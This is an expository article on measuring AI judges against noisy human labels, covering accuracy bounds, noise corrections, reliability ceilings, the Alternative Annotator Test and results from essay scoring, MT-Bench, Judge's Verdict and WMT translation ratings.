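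When annotators differ in accuracy, the proof covers only a version of this bound that averages agreement over every pairing, including each annotator with themselves, where agreement is always 100%. With three annotators, this raises the bound in the example to 91.3%. Xu and colleagues mostly leave out the self-pairings, which gives a bound that gets closer to the proven version as annotators are added but can fail when there are few. For the pair above, it gives 79.7%, just below their true average of 80%.

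The lower bound on the system's true accuracy is its agreement with the majority label, or with any other combined human label. This bound assumes that, on items the majority gets wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong one. The system can match the majority by being right along with it or by giving the same wrong label. Under the assumption, the system corrects the majority's mistakes at least as often as it repeats them, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the majority.

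If the assumption holds, a judge's score against majority labels is a minimum for its true accuracy. The 90% judge scores 85.4% against a majority of three because some of the labels are wrong. The judge may still find the same items hard as people do. Xu and colleagues give an example in which both assumptions hold even though the judge is right 80% of the time when the annotator is right and 60% of the time when the annotator is wrong. But the judge can't prefer the annotators' wrong answers, as it might if the same confident but false responses mislead both.

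To check the assumptions, Xu and colleagues made tasks with known answers. Ten online workers looked at each of 100 images containing 20 to 40 objects and named the most common colour or, in a separate task, the most common of five shapes. They were right 83.6% of the time on colour and 54.2% on shape. When one worker was right, another's chance of being right rose to 85.0% on colour and 58.6% on shape. On items where the human label was wrong, the weaker of two image-recognition systems was right 57.9% of the time on shape and the stronger one 89.5%. On colour, both systems were right every time.

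Both assumptions held, but the second was tested under easy conditions. The systems learned from generated images with correct labels and worked by counting the objects they detected, so they were unlikely to make the mistakes people make. A language model may be more likely to make them because it has learned from human writing.

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published results on two sets of human-labelled text. One asks how positive a film review is, and the other asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These are the strongest systems they list:

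| Task | Annotators' upper bound | Strict upper bound | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Sentence pairs, three labels | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% |

The systems pass on two of the three tasks. The method is conservative, so failing on the five-label task doesn't show that the system was worse than people. In the 75% example, the 90% judge would also fail, because it scores 85.4%, below the upper bound of 86.6%. With three annotators, a judge would need a true accuracy of about 91.4% to pass, or 96.7% under the strict bound, although the annotators are right only 85.4% of the time.

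Agreement figures from a finite test set can also be off by chance. Xu and colleagues account for this with Hoeffding's inequality, under which an average over N items has at most an e^(−2Nt²) chance of exceeding its true value by more than t. They divide the margin between the two bounds into an allowance for each, calculate the chance that each allowance is too small, and subtract both chances from 1. This gives a minimum confidence that the system is better than the average annotator. It was 0.9999 for the sentence-pair system, which had 10,000 test items, but only 0.62 for the two-label review system, which had 1,821.

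Those figures rest on the more lenient upper bound. With the strict bound, the same formula lowers the confidence for the sentence-pair system to roughly 0.7 and leaves none for the review system. Both systems had also trained on labels from the datasets that tested them, so they could easily have learned the annotators' habits, including their bad ones, and the second assumption is least safe when that happens. Human labels alone are not enough to test that assumption. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of reliably correct labels to check it. For an AI judge, these labels are most useful on items where the judge and the majority disagree.

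## Correcting a judge's score for noise in the labels

Xu and colleagues' method gives a minimum for a judge's true accuracy. With stronger assumptions about how annotators make mistakes, a researcher can estimate the accuracy itself from the judge's measured score and the noise level of the labels. The estimate can be wrong if those assumptions don't hold, or if the researcher uses the noise level of labels other than the ones the judge was scored against.

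### Percent agreement

When an item has more than two possible labels, two wrong annotators don't always agree with each other. The standard model for this case is symmetric noise. Every annotator gives the correct label with probability r and otherwise picks one of the wrong labels at random. With K possible labels there are K − 1 wrong ones, so

human–human agreement = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1)

The travel experts in *TripScore* provide a worked example. For each of 1,468 pairs of itineraries, three specialists chose the first plan, the second plan or neither, so K is 3. Any two specialists agreed on 71.69% of pairs on average. Solving the formula for r gives

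r = [1 + √((K − 1)(K × agreement − 1))] / K

- Three times 0.7169, minus 1, is 1.1507.
- Twice that is 2.3014, and its square root is 1.517.
- Adding 1 and dividing by 3 gives 0.839, the accuracy of one specialist.

*TripScore*'s own evaluator, which combines fixed rules with a few ratings from a language model, matched the specialists' labels on 60.29% of pairs. An evaluator with true accuracy a should match one specialist's label with probability ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) / (K − 1). Solving for a gives

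a = [(K − 1) × score + r − 1] / (Kr − 1)

The numerator is 2 × 0.6029 + 0.839 − 1 = 1.0448, and the denominator is 3 × 0.839 − 1 = 1.517. Dividing them gives a corrected accuracy of 68.9%, which is 8.6 points above the raw score of 60.3%.

Most of that gain arises because the formula assumes labels from one specialist, while *TripScore* scored its evaluator against the majority label of three, which is much more reliable. Under the same noise model, all three specialists are right on about 59% of pairs, and exactly two are right on another 34%. They split three ways on about 3%, and *TripScore* discards those pairs. On the rest, the majority label is right about 96% of the time. Replacing 0.839 with 0.96 gives a corrected accuracy of about 62%, less than two points above the raw score.

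*TripScore* also divides 68.9% by 83.9% and reports that the evaluator reaches 82.1% of the "human reliability ceiling". This ratio compares the evaluator's accuracy with one specialist's, not with a perfect evaluator's, which would be 100% after correction. Using the 62% figure instead of 68.9% lowers the ratio to about 74%.

To check the noise model, *TripScore* uses it to predict how often all three specialists agree. The prediction is about 59%, and they agreed on 59.0% of pairs. But the result would be similar if all the specialists agreed on 43% of pairs and each tossed a coin between the two plans on the rest. Their pairwise agreement would still be about 71.7%, and all three would agree on about 57.5% of pairs. With 1,468 pairs, sampling error alone is about 2.5 points either way, so the observed rate is consistent with both explanations. On the coin-toss pairs, there may be no correct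 label to estimate accuracy against.

The third option also fits the model badly, because a specialist who makes a mistake probably picks the worse plan more often than "neither". The effect is small. If every mistake were a vote for the other plan, the same agreement would imply an r of 82.9% instead of 83.9%.

### How noise shrinks the gap between two judges

With two possible labels and gold labels that are correct at rate g, a judge with true accuracy a scores

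score = (1 − g) + (2g − 1) × a

as long as its mistakes are independent of the label mistakes. The first term is the same for every judge, so it drops out of any comparison. The gap between two judges' scores is therefore the gap between their accuracies multiplied by 2g − 1. At g = 0.9 the factor is 0.8. Judges that are right 85% and 80% of the time score 78% and 74%, and a five-point lead appears as four points. At g = 0.75 it would appear as 2.5 points, and with coin-toss labels it would vanish.

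The same factor appears in the theory of training on noisy labels. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows that flipping each binary label with probability σ multiplies the signal in the data by 1 − 2σ, which equals 2g − 1 when σ is the share of wrong labels. If fewer than half the labels are wrong, this factor is positive, so the noise weakens the signal without changing its direction.

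Dividing an observed gap by 2g − 1 recovers the true gap, but it doesn't help a team decide whether the gap is real, because it enlarges the sampling error by the same factor. *TripScore*'s 95% interval for its evaluator's raw agreement runs from 53.4% to 66.7%, about 13 points. The correction for a single specialist's labels would widen it to about 17 points.

The ranking of judges is guaranteed to stay the same only if the noise is equally likely on every item and for every label. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that this uniform, symmetric noise is the only kind that guarantees the model with the best score on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. One of its experiments used decision trees of different depths, trained on data whose labels were switched from a class to one particular wrong class at a rate of 42%. The depth with the best score on noisy labels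 was 18% less accurate on clean labels than the best depth.

Annotators who check answers can easily have unequal error rates, for example if they approve plausible wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for this case. The correction requires knowing what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers the annotators approve.

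In an invented set of 2,000 answers, annotators approve 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, for a total of 1,450. The judge approves 1,320, of which the annotators also approve 1,209. If we treat the annotators' labels as correct, the judge looks lax, because it approves 111 of the 550 answers they rejected, or 20%.

Let G be the number of right answers the judge approves and B the number of wrong ones, so G + B = 1,320. If the judge and annotators make their mistakes independently, the number of answers both approve should be 0.95G + 0.20B = 1,209. Solving the two equations gives G = 1,260 and B = 60. The same method, applied to the annotators' 1,450 approvals, gives 1,400 right answers and 600 wrong ones. The judge therefore approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the annotators' errors had roughly doubled its apparent rate of false approvals.

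This correction needs the annotators' error rates. Agreement between annotators isn't enough to determine those rates, so a team has to measure them on items whose correct labels it has established by a more reliable method.

### Ratings, reliability and the square-root ceiling

For ratings on a scale, the usual tool is classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires. It treats each score as a sum:

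score = true value + error

The true value of an answer is the average score that the whole population of such raters would give it. Errors average zero and are unrelated to the true value and to other raters' errors. Reliability is then the share of the variance in scores that comes from the true values:

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the true values have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, reliability is 0.8. Under this definition, a bias that every rater shares counts as part of the true value, so if all raters overrate long answers, long answers have higher true values.

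In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published the correction for attenuation, which estimates how strongly two quantities would correlate without measurement error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Random error in the human ratings doesn't change their covariance with the judge's scores, but it does increase their standard deviation. Correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the error multiplies it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Even a judge that gives every answer its exact true value can't be expected to correlate with noisy ratings at more than √reliability, which is the noise ceiling for ratings.

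Many judges also add noise of their own, because their scores change from run to run. Correcting for both the judge's noise and the human noise estimates how well the judge would do if a team averaged many of its runs. If the team will run the judge only once per answer, it is better to correct only for the human noise. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares patterns in human and language-model questionnaire answers, also corrects only for noise on the human side.

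*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works through the full calculation. Its system describes street photographs in words and predicts from the description how safe people would feel there. Volunteers rated 494 photographs from 1 to 5, with an average of 7.4 ratings each, and two people who saw the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. The correlation between the system's predictions and the average ratings was 0.262.

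To estimate the reliability of those averages, Parkinson and colleagues split each photograph's raters into two random halves, averaged each half and correlated the two sets of averages. Over 2,000 random splits the correlation was 0.356. This is too low for the full averages, because each half has only half the raters. The Spearman–Brown formula makes up for that:

reliability of the average of k ratings = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

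Here r₁ is the reliability of a single rating. The formula works because averaging k ratings doesn't change the variance of the true values but divides the variance of the errors by k. For twice as many raters, substituting 0.356 for r₁ and 2 for k gives 0.525, whose square root is about 0.72. (Parkinson and colleagues give 0.737, which doesn't quite match their reliability figure.) The corrected correlation is 0.262 / 0.72, or about 0.36.

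Parkinson and colleagues then tried a second system that had done 44% better on their benchmark. It reached only 0.250 on the photographs, although the two systems' predictions had little in common. The researchers suggest that a shared constraint outside the models limits both. That constraint can't be noise in the ratings, because both systems are far below the ceiling and would reach only about 0.36 with noise-free ratings. A more likely cause is that the second system trained on only 49 labelled images from elsewhere.

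The reliability of a gold label depends heavily on how many raters it averages. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used recordings of English learners in conversation, each rated for fluency by about 80 trained raters. The average of all 80 has a reliability of 0.979, from which Uehara derives a single-rater reliability of 0.371. Uehara's automated scorer combines speech timing, such as the length of pauses, with a language model's judgment of the transcript. Its scores correlated at 0.818 with the 80-rater average on 130 speeches.

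Working from these figures, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the scores to expect if fewer people had rated each speech:

| Raters averaged for the label | Reliability | Perfect judge (ceiling) | One more human rater | Uehara's scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

The scorer is the same in every row, and only the labels improve. With three raters per speech, a common number in judge studies, a score of 0.66 would be 83% of the highest score possible with those labels and well above what another trained human would get. A reader who expected a good judge to approach 1 would mistake it for a mediocre score.

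Most of the gain comes from the first few raters. Going from one rater to three raises the ceiling by 0.19, while going from 10 to 80 raises it by only about 0.06.

The column for one more human rater shows the human-like bar, which is the square root of r₁ times the reliability of the label. For the 80-rater average, this formula predicts a correlation of 0.60. Uehara measured an average of 0.62 when correlating individual raters with the consensus, which is good evidence that the model fits these raters on average. But the median rater reached 0.73, so a minority of poor raters must have pulled the average down. The scorer is above both figures, but in a closer case, the choice between mean and median could decide whether a judge counts as human-like.

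### Ceilings for automated essay scoring

Uehara took both formulas from Uto's *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026). Automated essay scorers predate AI judges and raise the same question, because researchers test them against human marks. The field's standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point miss counts sixteen times as much as a one-point miss. Essay datasets usually have two human scores per essay and use their average or sum as the gold label.

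Uto defines a theoretical ceiling, the score of a perfect model, and a human-like ceiling, the score of a model that is as noisy as one human rater. For correlation, the first is √(reliability of the average) and the second is √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the average). A known approximation extends both ceilings to weighted kappa. Weighted kappa is close to the correlation when the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread, and lower otherwise. In simulations, the approximation was off by 0.005 on average.

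Uto also proves that human–human agreement is lower than the theoretical ceiling. In the simplest case, the scores of two equally noisy raters correlate at r₁. By the Spearman–Brown formula, their average has a reliability of 2r₁ / (1 + r₁), which is larger than r₁ whenever r₁ is between 0 and 1. The ceiling is the square root of that reliability, and the square root is larger still because the reliability is below 1. If the raters correlate at 0.5, the reliability is 0.667 and the ceiling is 0.816. Uto's proof also covers raters with unequal amounts of noise. The gap is wider with weighted kappa, because kappa falls if one rater is harsher than the other.

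The simulation tests this with known true scores. Uto generated 1,000 essays with true scores from 0 to 10, added random error to make two raters' scores, and rounded the average to get the gold label. The perfect model simply gives the true score. These are averages over 100 runs, all in weighted kappa:

| Rater noise (standard deviation) | Perfect model's actual score | Theoretical ceiling | Human-like ceiling | Human–human agreement |
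|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.965 |
| 1.0 | 0.961 | 0.972 | 0.919 | 0.895 |
| 2.0 | 0.890 | 0.901 | 0.749 | 0.683 |
| 3.0 | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.563 | 0.482 |

In the simulation, the ceiling estimated from the two raters' scores alone is always within about 0.01 of the perfect model's actual score. Human–human agreement approximates the ceiling fairly well when raters are precise, but at a noise level of 2.0 it is more than 0.2 too low. Because the simulated raters follow the theory's assumptions, the simulation shows that the formulas still work when scores are rounded and the scale is limited, but not that real raters follow those assumptions.

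Uto then applied the ceilings to two public sets of essays. ASAP has eight essay questions with between 723 and 1,805 essays each. ELLIPSE has essays by English learners, which two raters from a pool of 26 scored on six traits such as grammar and vocabulary. Uto trained a scorer based on BERT, a language model from 2018, and added published results for a stronger scorer on each set, NPCR (2022) for ASAP and MTAA (2024) for ELLIPSE. The averages in weighted kappa are:

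| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Human–human agreement | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| BERT scorer | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published scorer | 0.817 | 0.685 |

On both benchmarks, the stronger scorers were still more than 0.1 below the theoretical ceiling, although using human–human agreement as the limit would have suggested they had no room left to improve. The comparison is loose because the published scorers used slightly different labels or a different split of the essays, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

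The averages also don't show that the BERT scorer beat the human-like ceiling on only three of the eight ASAP questions, the three on which human raters agreed least. On the question where raters agreed most, it fell well short of the ceiling, with 0.764 against 0.885. Matching one human is easier when human raters are unreliable, so "human-like" is a low standard on a noisy benchmark.

The main weakness, as Uto acknowledges, is the assumption that raters' errors are independent. If raters err in the same direction on the same essays, averaging doesn't remove the error, and the real ceiling for a model that scores the essays correctly is lower than the formula gives.

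### A typical annotator's score and a perfect judge's score

Researchers often call both of these figures a ceiling, and they are easy to confuse. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) report both for the same data. They asked 304 people how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given feature, such as "a chiseled jawline". They then asked 16 language models the same thing and correlated the models' ratings with the human averages.

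The first figure is leave-one-out agreement, here a correlation averaged over all the raters, which gives the score of a typical rater. The second comes from the intraclass correlation, which estimates reliability by separating variance between items from variance between people who rated the same item. The square root of the intraclass correlation is the expected score of a perfect judge.

In the table of speaking scores, the perfect judge's score climbs towards 1 as the panel grows, because the panel's average becomes less noisy. But the single rater's score levels off at about 0.61, the square root of 0.371, because adding raters doesn't reduce that rater's own noise. If a team doubles its panel but still uses leave-one-out agreement as the ceiling, the ceiling will barely move.

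Wan and colleagues warn that sampling noise may lift models above either the perfect judge's score or leave-one-out agreement. Luck is a likely explanation when a model exceeds the perfect judge's score, but any judge that predicts the average better than one person does will exceed leave-one-out agreement without it. In their data, models' correlations for women and non-binary people clustered around or above leave-one-out agreement.

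Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, make a related slip. They had people rate how strongly a property applies to a word, either on its own or in one of two kinds of sentence, and compared the average of eight people's ratings with the average rating of four language models. They divide the models' correlation by the perfect judge's score and describe a result of 1 as human-level agreement. It would be perfect agreement. A single person's correlation, divided in the same way, would be the square root of single-rater reliability:

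| | Words alone | Sentence weakening the property | Sentence strengthening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rating | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Reliability of eight ratings | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Perfect judge | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Models' raw correlation | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Models, corrected | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| One person, corrected | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

So the models were already well above a typical person in all three conditions. The correction also helps compare conditions. The models' raw score is lower for the weakening sentences than for words alone, but the human ratings are also less reliable for those sentences, and the corrected scores are nearly equal.

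A third mistake is to use the reliability itself as the ceiling, without taking its square root. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, reports intraclass correlations for a single reviewer and for the average of several, and treats them as the ceiling for judge–human agreement. For a correlation, the ceiling is the square root of the figure for the average. A reliability of 0.72 puts the ceiling at 0.85, so a judge that scores 0.78 is above the reliability but still below the ceiling. *BenGER*'s main test, Calderon and colleagues' version of leave-one-out agreement, is sounder.

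### When the correction misleads

All of these corrections divide by an estimate of the noise, and teams often estimate it from very few items. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 yes-or-no items and agree on 75. A 95% interval for their true agreement runs from about 66.5% to 83.5%, which corresponds to annotator accuracy between 79% and 91%. If a judge scores 78.3% against one annotator, its corrected accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, before counting the uncertainty in the judge's own score.

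Ratings have the same problem, and it gets worse as reliability falls. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges, compares the judges' scores with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. The median correlation between random halves of the raters was only 0.049, which gives a reliability of 0.093 and a ceiling of about 0.30. But the interval for that correlation runs from 0.010 to 0.087, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40. A judge with a correlation of 0.20 would have a corrected score of 0.67 if the ceiling is 0.30, 0.50 if it is 0.40, and 1.4 if it is 0.14.

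The audit also shows how much the ceiling depends on what the researchers average. When they grouped the same ratings into broad families of occupations, reliability rose to 0.731 and the ceiling to about 0.85. The paper rightly presents 0.30 as context, not as a universal ceiling. The 0.30 figure also mixes two sources of variation, because raters in the same occupation could be rating different tasks. Separating disagreement between raters from differences between tasks would require repeated ratings of the same response.

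A correlation can't exceed 1, so a corrected value above 1 is a sign that something went wrong. With percent agreement, the corrected value exceeds 1 whenever the judge's raw score is higher than the estimated accuracy of the labels. The judge may have scored high by chance, or the team may have overestimated the noise. The judge and the annotators may also make the same mistakes, which the formula counts as extra accuracy because it assumes their errors are independent.

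*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has an example of the second cause. It correlates a measure of judge accuracy with another noisy statistic and corrects for the noise in both. When the calculation leaves out the Spearman–Brown step, it uses the reliability of half the data in place of the reliability of the whole. For one dataset, on peer reviews, the corrected correlation then exceeds 1 in 42% of random resamples. The paper prints the observed values and the reliabilities beside the corrected values, so a reader can see how much of each result comes from the correction. *Tracing Psychometric Inference* instead replaces impossible values with 1. This keeps the results tidy, but a value of 1 might then mean either a perfect relationship or a bad reliability estimate, and a reader needs the raw figure before accepting either explanation.

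Correction barely changes a judge's score when raters agree closely. The average score from Tiwari's nine annotators has a reliability of 0.996, so correction raises the weaker judge's correlation only from 0.275 to about 0.276.

A noise estimate also applies only to the annotators it was measured on. Suppose a team finds that its trainee annotators are right 85.4% of the time, then scores a judge at 85% against gold labels from experts who are right 95% of the time. The judge's true accuracy is about 89%, but correcting with the trainees' figure would give 99%. Parkinson and colleagues note that their own ceiling limits agreement only with the population their volunteers came from. In their data, the system's predictions correlated at 0.261 with the ratings of women and girls and at 0.138 with everyone else's, though the groups were small and the difference could be due to chance.

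Raters' reliability depends on how much the answers they rate vary in quality. Raters whose errors have a variance of 1 reach a reliability of 0.8 on answers whose true quality has a variance of 4. If the variance in true quality is only 1, the same raters reach a reliability of 0.5, and the ceiling drops from 0.89 to 0.71. A team that estimates reliability on a mixture of weak and strong models' answers therefore can't use that ceiling for a comparison of two leading models, whose answers differ much less. It would need several people to rate a sample of those answers too.

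## Judges that match the human majority better than individual humans do

If a judge is more accurate than one annotator and makes mistakes independently of the annotators, it should match the majority of the other annotators more often than that annotator does. Several studies report judges that do this or come close to it. How much these results mean depends on whether the researchers compared the judge with one person, a majority or experts, and whether the label included the human's own vote.

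### MT-Bench and the Alternative Annotator Test

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in 2023, when asking a language model which of two chatbot answers is better was still new. According to Han and colleagues, MT-Bench showed that strong judges can approximate people's preferences on general chat questions.

Calderon and colleagues later tested six newer judges on 120 MT-Bench comparisons, with three experts as annotators and three possible labels. Two experts gave the same label 66% of the time, and GPT-4o, the best judge, matched the majority label 68% of the time. The higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o did better than the experts, because a majority label is normally easier to match than one person's.

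The Alternative Annotator Test compares the judge and the human on equal terms:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, score the judge by the share of the remaining annotators whose label it matches, and score the left-out annotator the same way. (For ratings, the score is the distance from the others' ratings.)
2. Find the share of items on which the judge scores at least as well as the annotator. This is the judge's advantage probability. Calculate the annotator's in the same way. Ties count for both.
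3. Test whether the judge's probability is significantly higher than the annotator's minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper a judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The left-out annotator's own vote never counts towards the label. To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average the judge's advantage probability over all annotators. They prove that, when items have fixed labels, a judge that always gives the majority label gets a perfect score of 1. Such a judge would get this score even if the majority were wrong on some items.

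They ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier. With plain instructions, at least one judge passed on eight of the ten. The exceptions were MT-Bench and SummEval, a set of rated summaries. Two judges passed on SummEval once they had seen four worked examples, but none ever passed on MT-Bench. These are the results for the best judge on each of the five datasets with fixed labels:

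| Dataset | Annotators | Two annotators agree | Judge matches majority | Average advantage probability | Annotators beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX (how two words are related) | 8 crowd workers | 33% | 39% | 0.74 | 50% |
| LGBTeen (emotional support for queer youth) | 4 experts | 69% | 63% | 0.77 | 75% |
| MT-Bench | 3 experts | 66% | 68% | 0.77 | 0% |
| Framing (climate articles) | 4 trained | 79% | 80% | 0.92 | 100% |
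| CEBaB-A (opinions in restaurant reviews) | 10 crowd workers | 86% | 91% | 0.94 | 90% |

On LGBTeen, the allowance let GPT-4o "beat" three of the four experts even though it matched the majority less often than two experts matched each other.

When yes-or-no items have three annotators each, the judge and the left-out annotator tie if they give the same label or if the other two annotators split. Otherwise, whichever one matches the other two wins. The judge's lead in advantage probability therefore equals its lead in average agreement with the other two annotators, so an ε of 0.2 lets a judge pass with agreement up to 20 points below the humans'.

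If annotators agree with each other on 75% of items, a judge that agrees with them on only 56% will pass, given enough items. If all mistakes are independent, that judge is right about 58% of the time and the annotators are right about 85% of the time.

Passing the test therefore means that a judge is an acceptable substitute for a person given its lower cost, as Calderon and colleagues intended. It doesn't mean that the judge matches the group better than a person does. To support that claim, they recommend setting ε to 0. When they varied ε for four of the models, none passed with ε below 0.05 on any dataset except CEBaB-S, in which crowd workers gave star ratings to restaurant reviews.

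The judges that failed at a low ε weren't necessarily worse than people, because small leads are hard to detect. In the earlier example, the judge is right 90% of the time and annotators agree on 75% of items. The judge leads by 3.3 points, and a team would need about 400 items for even a 50% chance of detecting that lead at an ε of 0. The 50 to 100 items that Calderon and colleagues recommend are enough only with a generous ε.

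### Weak annotators and lopsided labels

Calderon and colleagues warn that a team could also pass the test by choosing weak annotators. In their simulations with four possible labels, annotators who ignored the item and guessed 10% of the time had a kappa of about 0.8 with each other, while those who guessed 50% of the time had a kappa of about 0.2. The more the annotators guessed compared with the judge, the fewer items the judge needed to pass. When the annotators' guessing rate was more than 30 percentage points above the judge's, the judge could pass even at an ε of 0. Such a judge is better than those annotators but may still be poor.

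They ask researchers to report human–human agreement alongside the result and, if that agreement is low, to use an ε of 0.1 or less and label more items.

WAX suggests that these precautions may not be enough. Its crowd workers chose among 16 relationships and agreed with each other only a third of the time. Two judges passed at an ε of 0.1 even though neither matched the majority on more than 39% of items. With so many labels, the judge and the left-out annotator often both disagree with everyone else, and each such tie counts in the judge's favour.

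A judge can also do well by giving the scores that annotators usually give. On SummEval, Mistral-v3 had the highest average advantage probability of the six judges, although its ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.12. Its lead came from one of the four qualities that annotators rated, whether a summary is consistent with its source. The annotators gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 gave it nearly as often, while the other five judges gave it about 30% of the time.

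Mistral-v3 could match the human majority by giving full marks about as often as the annotators did, with hardly any ability to tell good summaries from bad ones. Calderon and colleagues propose reweighting the items when one label dominates.

Results also vary within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every judge passed on questions about colour, but the judges did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. On LGBTeen, all of them passed on sensitivity and failed on four of the other nine qualities, often those that call for more emotional intelligence or context. Han and colleagues report that *JUDGE-BENCH*, a 2024 collection of 20 datasets by Bavaresco and colleagues, also found large differences between models, properties being judged and types of data, and recommends checking a judge against people for each use. A judge that beats individual annotators on one task may do worse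 than them on another.

### Human-like and super-consistent judges

In *Judge's Verdict*, 54 judges and three annotators marked answers against a reference answer. Han and colleagues tested the judges in two steps, first correlating each judge's marks with the average of the three annotators' marks. Thirty-six judges reached the minimum correlation of 0.80.

They then calculated each judge's kappa with each annotator separately and averaged the three. The paper says that its top judges agree with "human consensus" more than people agree with each other, but this comparison is with single people. No annotator's own vote can distort it. The result is a z-score:

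z = (judge's average kappa − average kappa between humans) / standard deviation of the kappas between humans

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if its z-score is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Of the 36 judges, 23 were human-like, four were super-consistent and nine were neither. These are all four super-consistent judges and a selection of the others:

| Judge | Kappa with annotators | z-score | Group |
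|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.813 | 1.45 | Super-consistent |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.811 | 1.43 | Super-consistent |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.812 | 1.34 | Super-consistent |
| Bagel-34B | 0.804 | 1.01 | Super-consistent |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 | 0.90 | Human-like |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.792 | 0.41 | Human-like |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.780 | −0.04 | Human-like |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.768 | −0.44 | Human-like |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.753 | −0.96 | Human-like |
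| GPT-4o | 0.728 | −1.55 | Neither |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 0.720 | −1.85 | Neither |

The average kappa between humans was 0.801, so the best judge is ahead by 0.012. With 1,994 items, sampling error alone is probably about that large. Each judge also marks every answer twice, with the answers in a different order each time. Averaging the two marks removes some of the judge's noise, while the annotators had no second reading to average.

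The boundary between the groups is also fragile. GPT-4.5 has a higher kappa than Bagel-34B but falls in the lower group. With a cut-off of 0.5 instead of 1, six judges would count as super-consistent, and with 1.5, none would.

The z-scores don't quite follow from the formula either. GPT-4.1's kappa is below the human average of 0.801, so its z-score should be negative, but the reported value is 0.41. Han and colleagues explain that they calculate z-scores in a mixed group of three people and one judge, where the human average shifts with the judge. But their formula averages only the pairs of humans, which don't change when a judge joins the group. The kappas are safer to rely on, and by that measure only five of the 54 judges scored above the human average.

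The super-consistent judges are far from perfect. The annotators' overall agreement, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.79. If we treat this as the reliability of one annotator's marks, a perfect judge would have a correlation of about √0.79, or 0.89, with a single annotator and 0.96 with the average of three. One more human would have a correlation of 0.85 with that average. The best judge reached 0.88, and about a dozen scored above 0.85, so it is plausible that these judges match the group slightly better than another annotator would.

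Han and colleagues say their benchmark can't show whether super-consistent judges are better. These judges may find the correct mark more reliably than one person does, but they may also follow the usual human view and miss subtleties over which people disagree for good reasons. Han and colleagues suggest testing them on synthetic items with unambiguous answers or against a consensus of experts.

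Some of the rankings make it hard to treat agreement as a measure of quality. GPT-5 was in neither group, while Llama-3-70B, a much older model, came near the top. GPT-5 might be worse at this task, mark more strictly than the annotators, or notice faults they missed. A kappa of 0.720 is compatible with any of these explanations.

### Professional translators as the reference

Machine translation researchers found an early case of automatic scores beating human ones by bringing in more skilled raters. Each year, people rate the output of translation systems entered in a contest at the WMT conference, and researchers test automatic metrics, programs that score a translation, against those ratings. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators reassess output from the 2020 contest, including human translations that served as references.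 They covered 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English.

Three translators assessed each segment in the context of its document. They marked each error and its severity, up to five errors per segment, rather than giving an overall impression. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a trivial punctuation error and 25 for a completely garbled segment. Freitag and colleagues averaged the three translators' totals.

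The contest's own raters were crowd workers for Chinese and a mix of researchers and translators for German. Their ranking of the systems correlated weakly with the professionals' ranking for German and negatively for Chinese. They ranked one human translation into German, a deliberately free paraphrase, last of ten, while the professionals ranked it third, behind the two other human translations.

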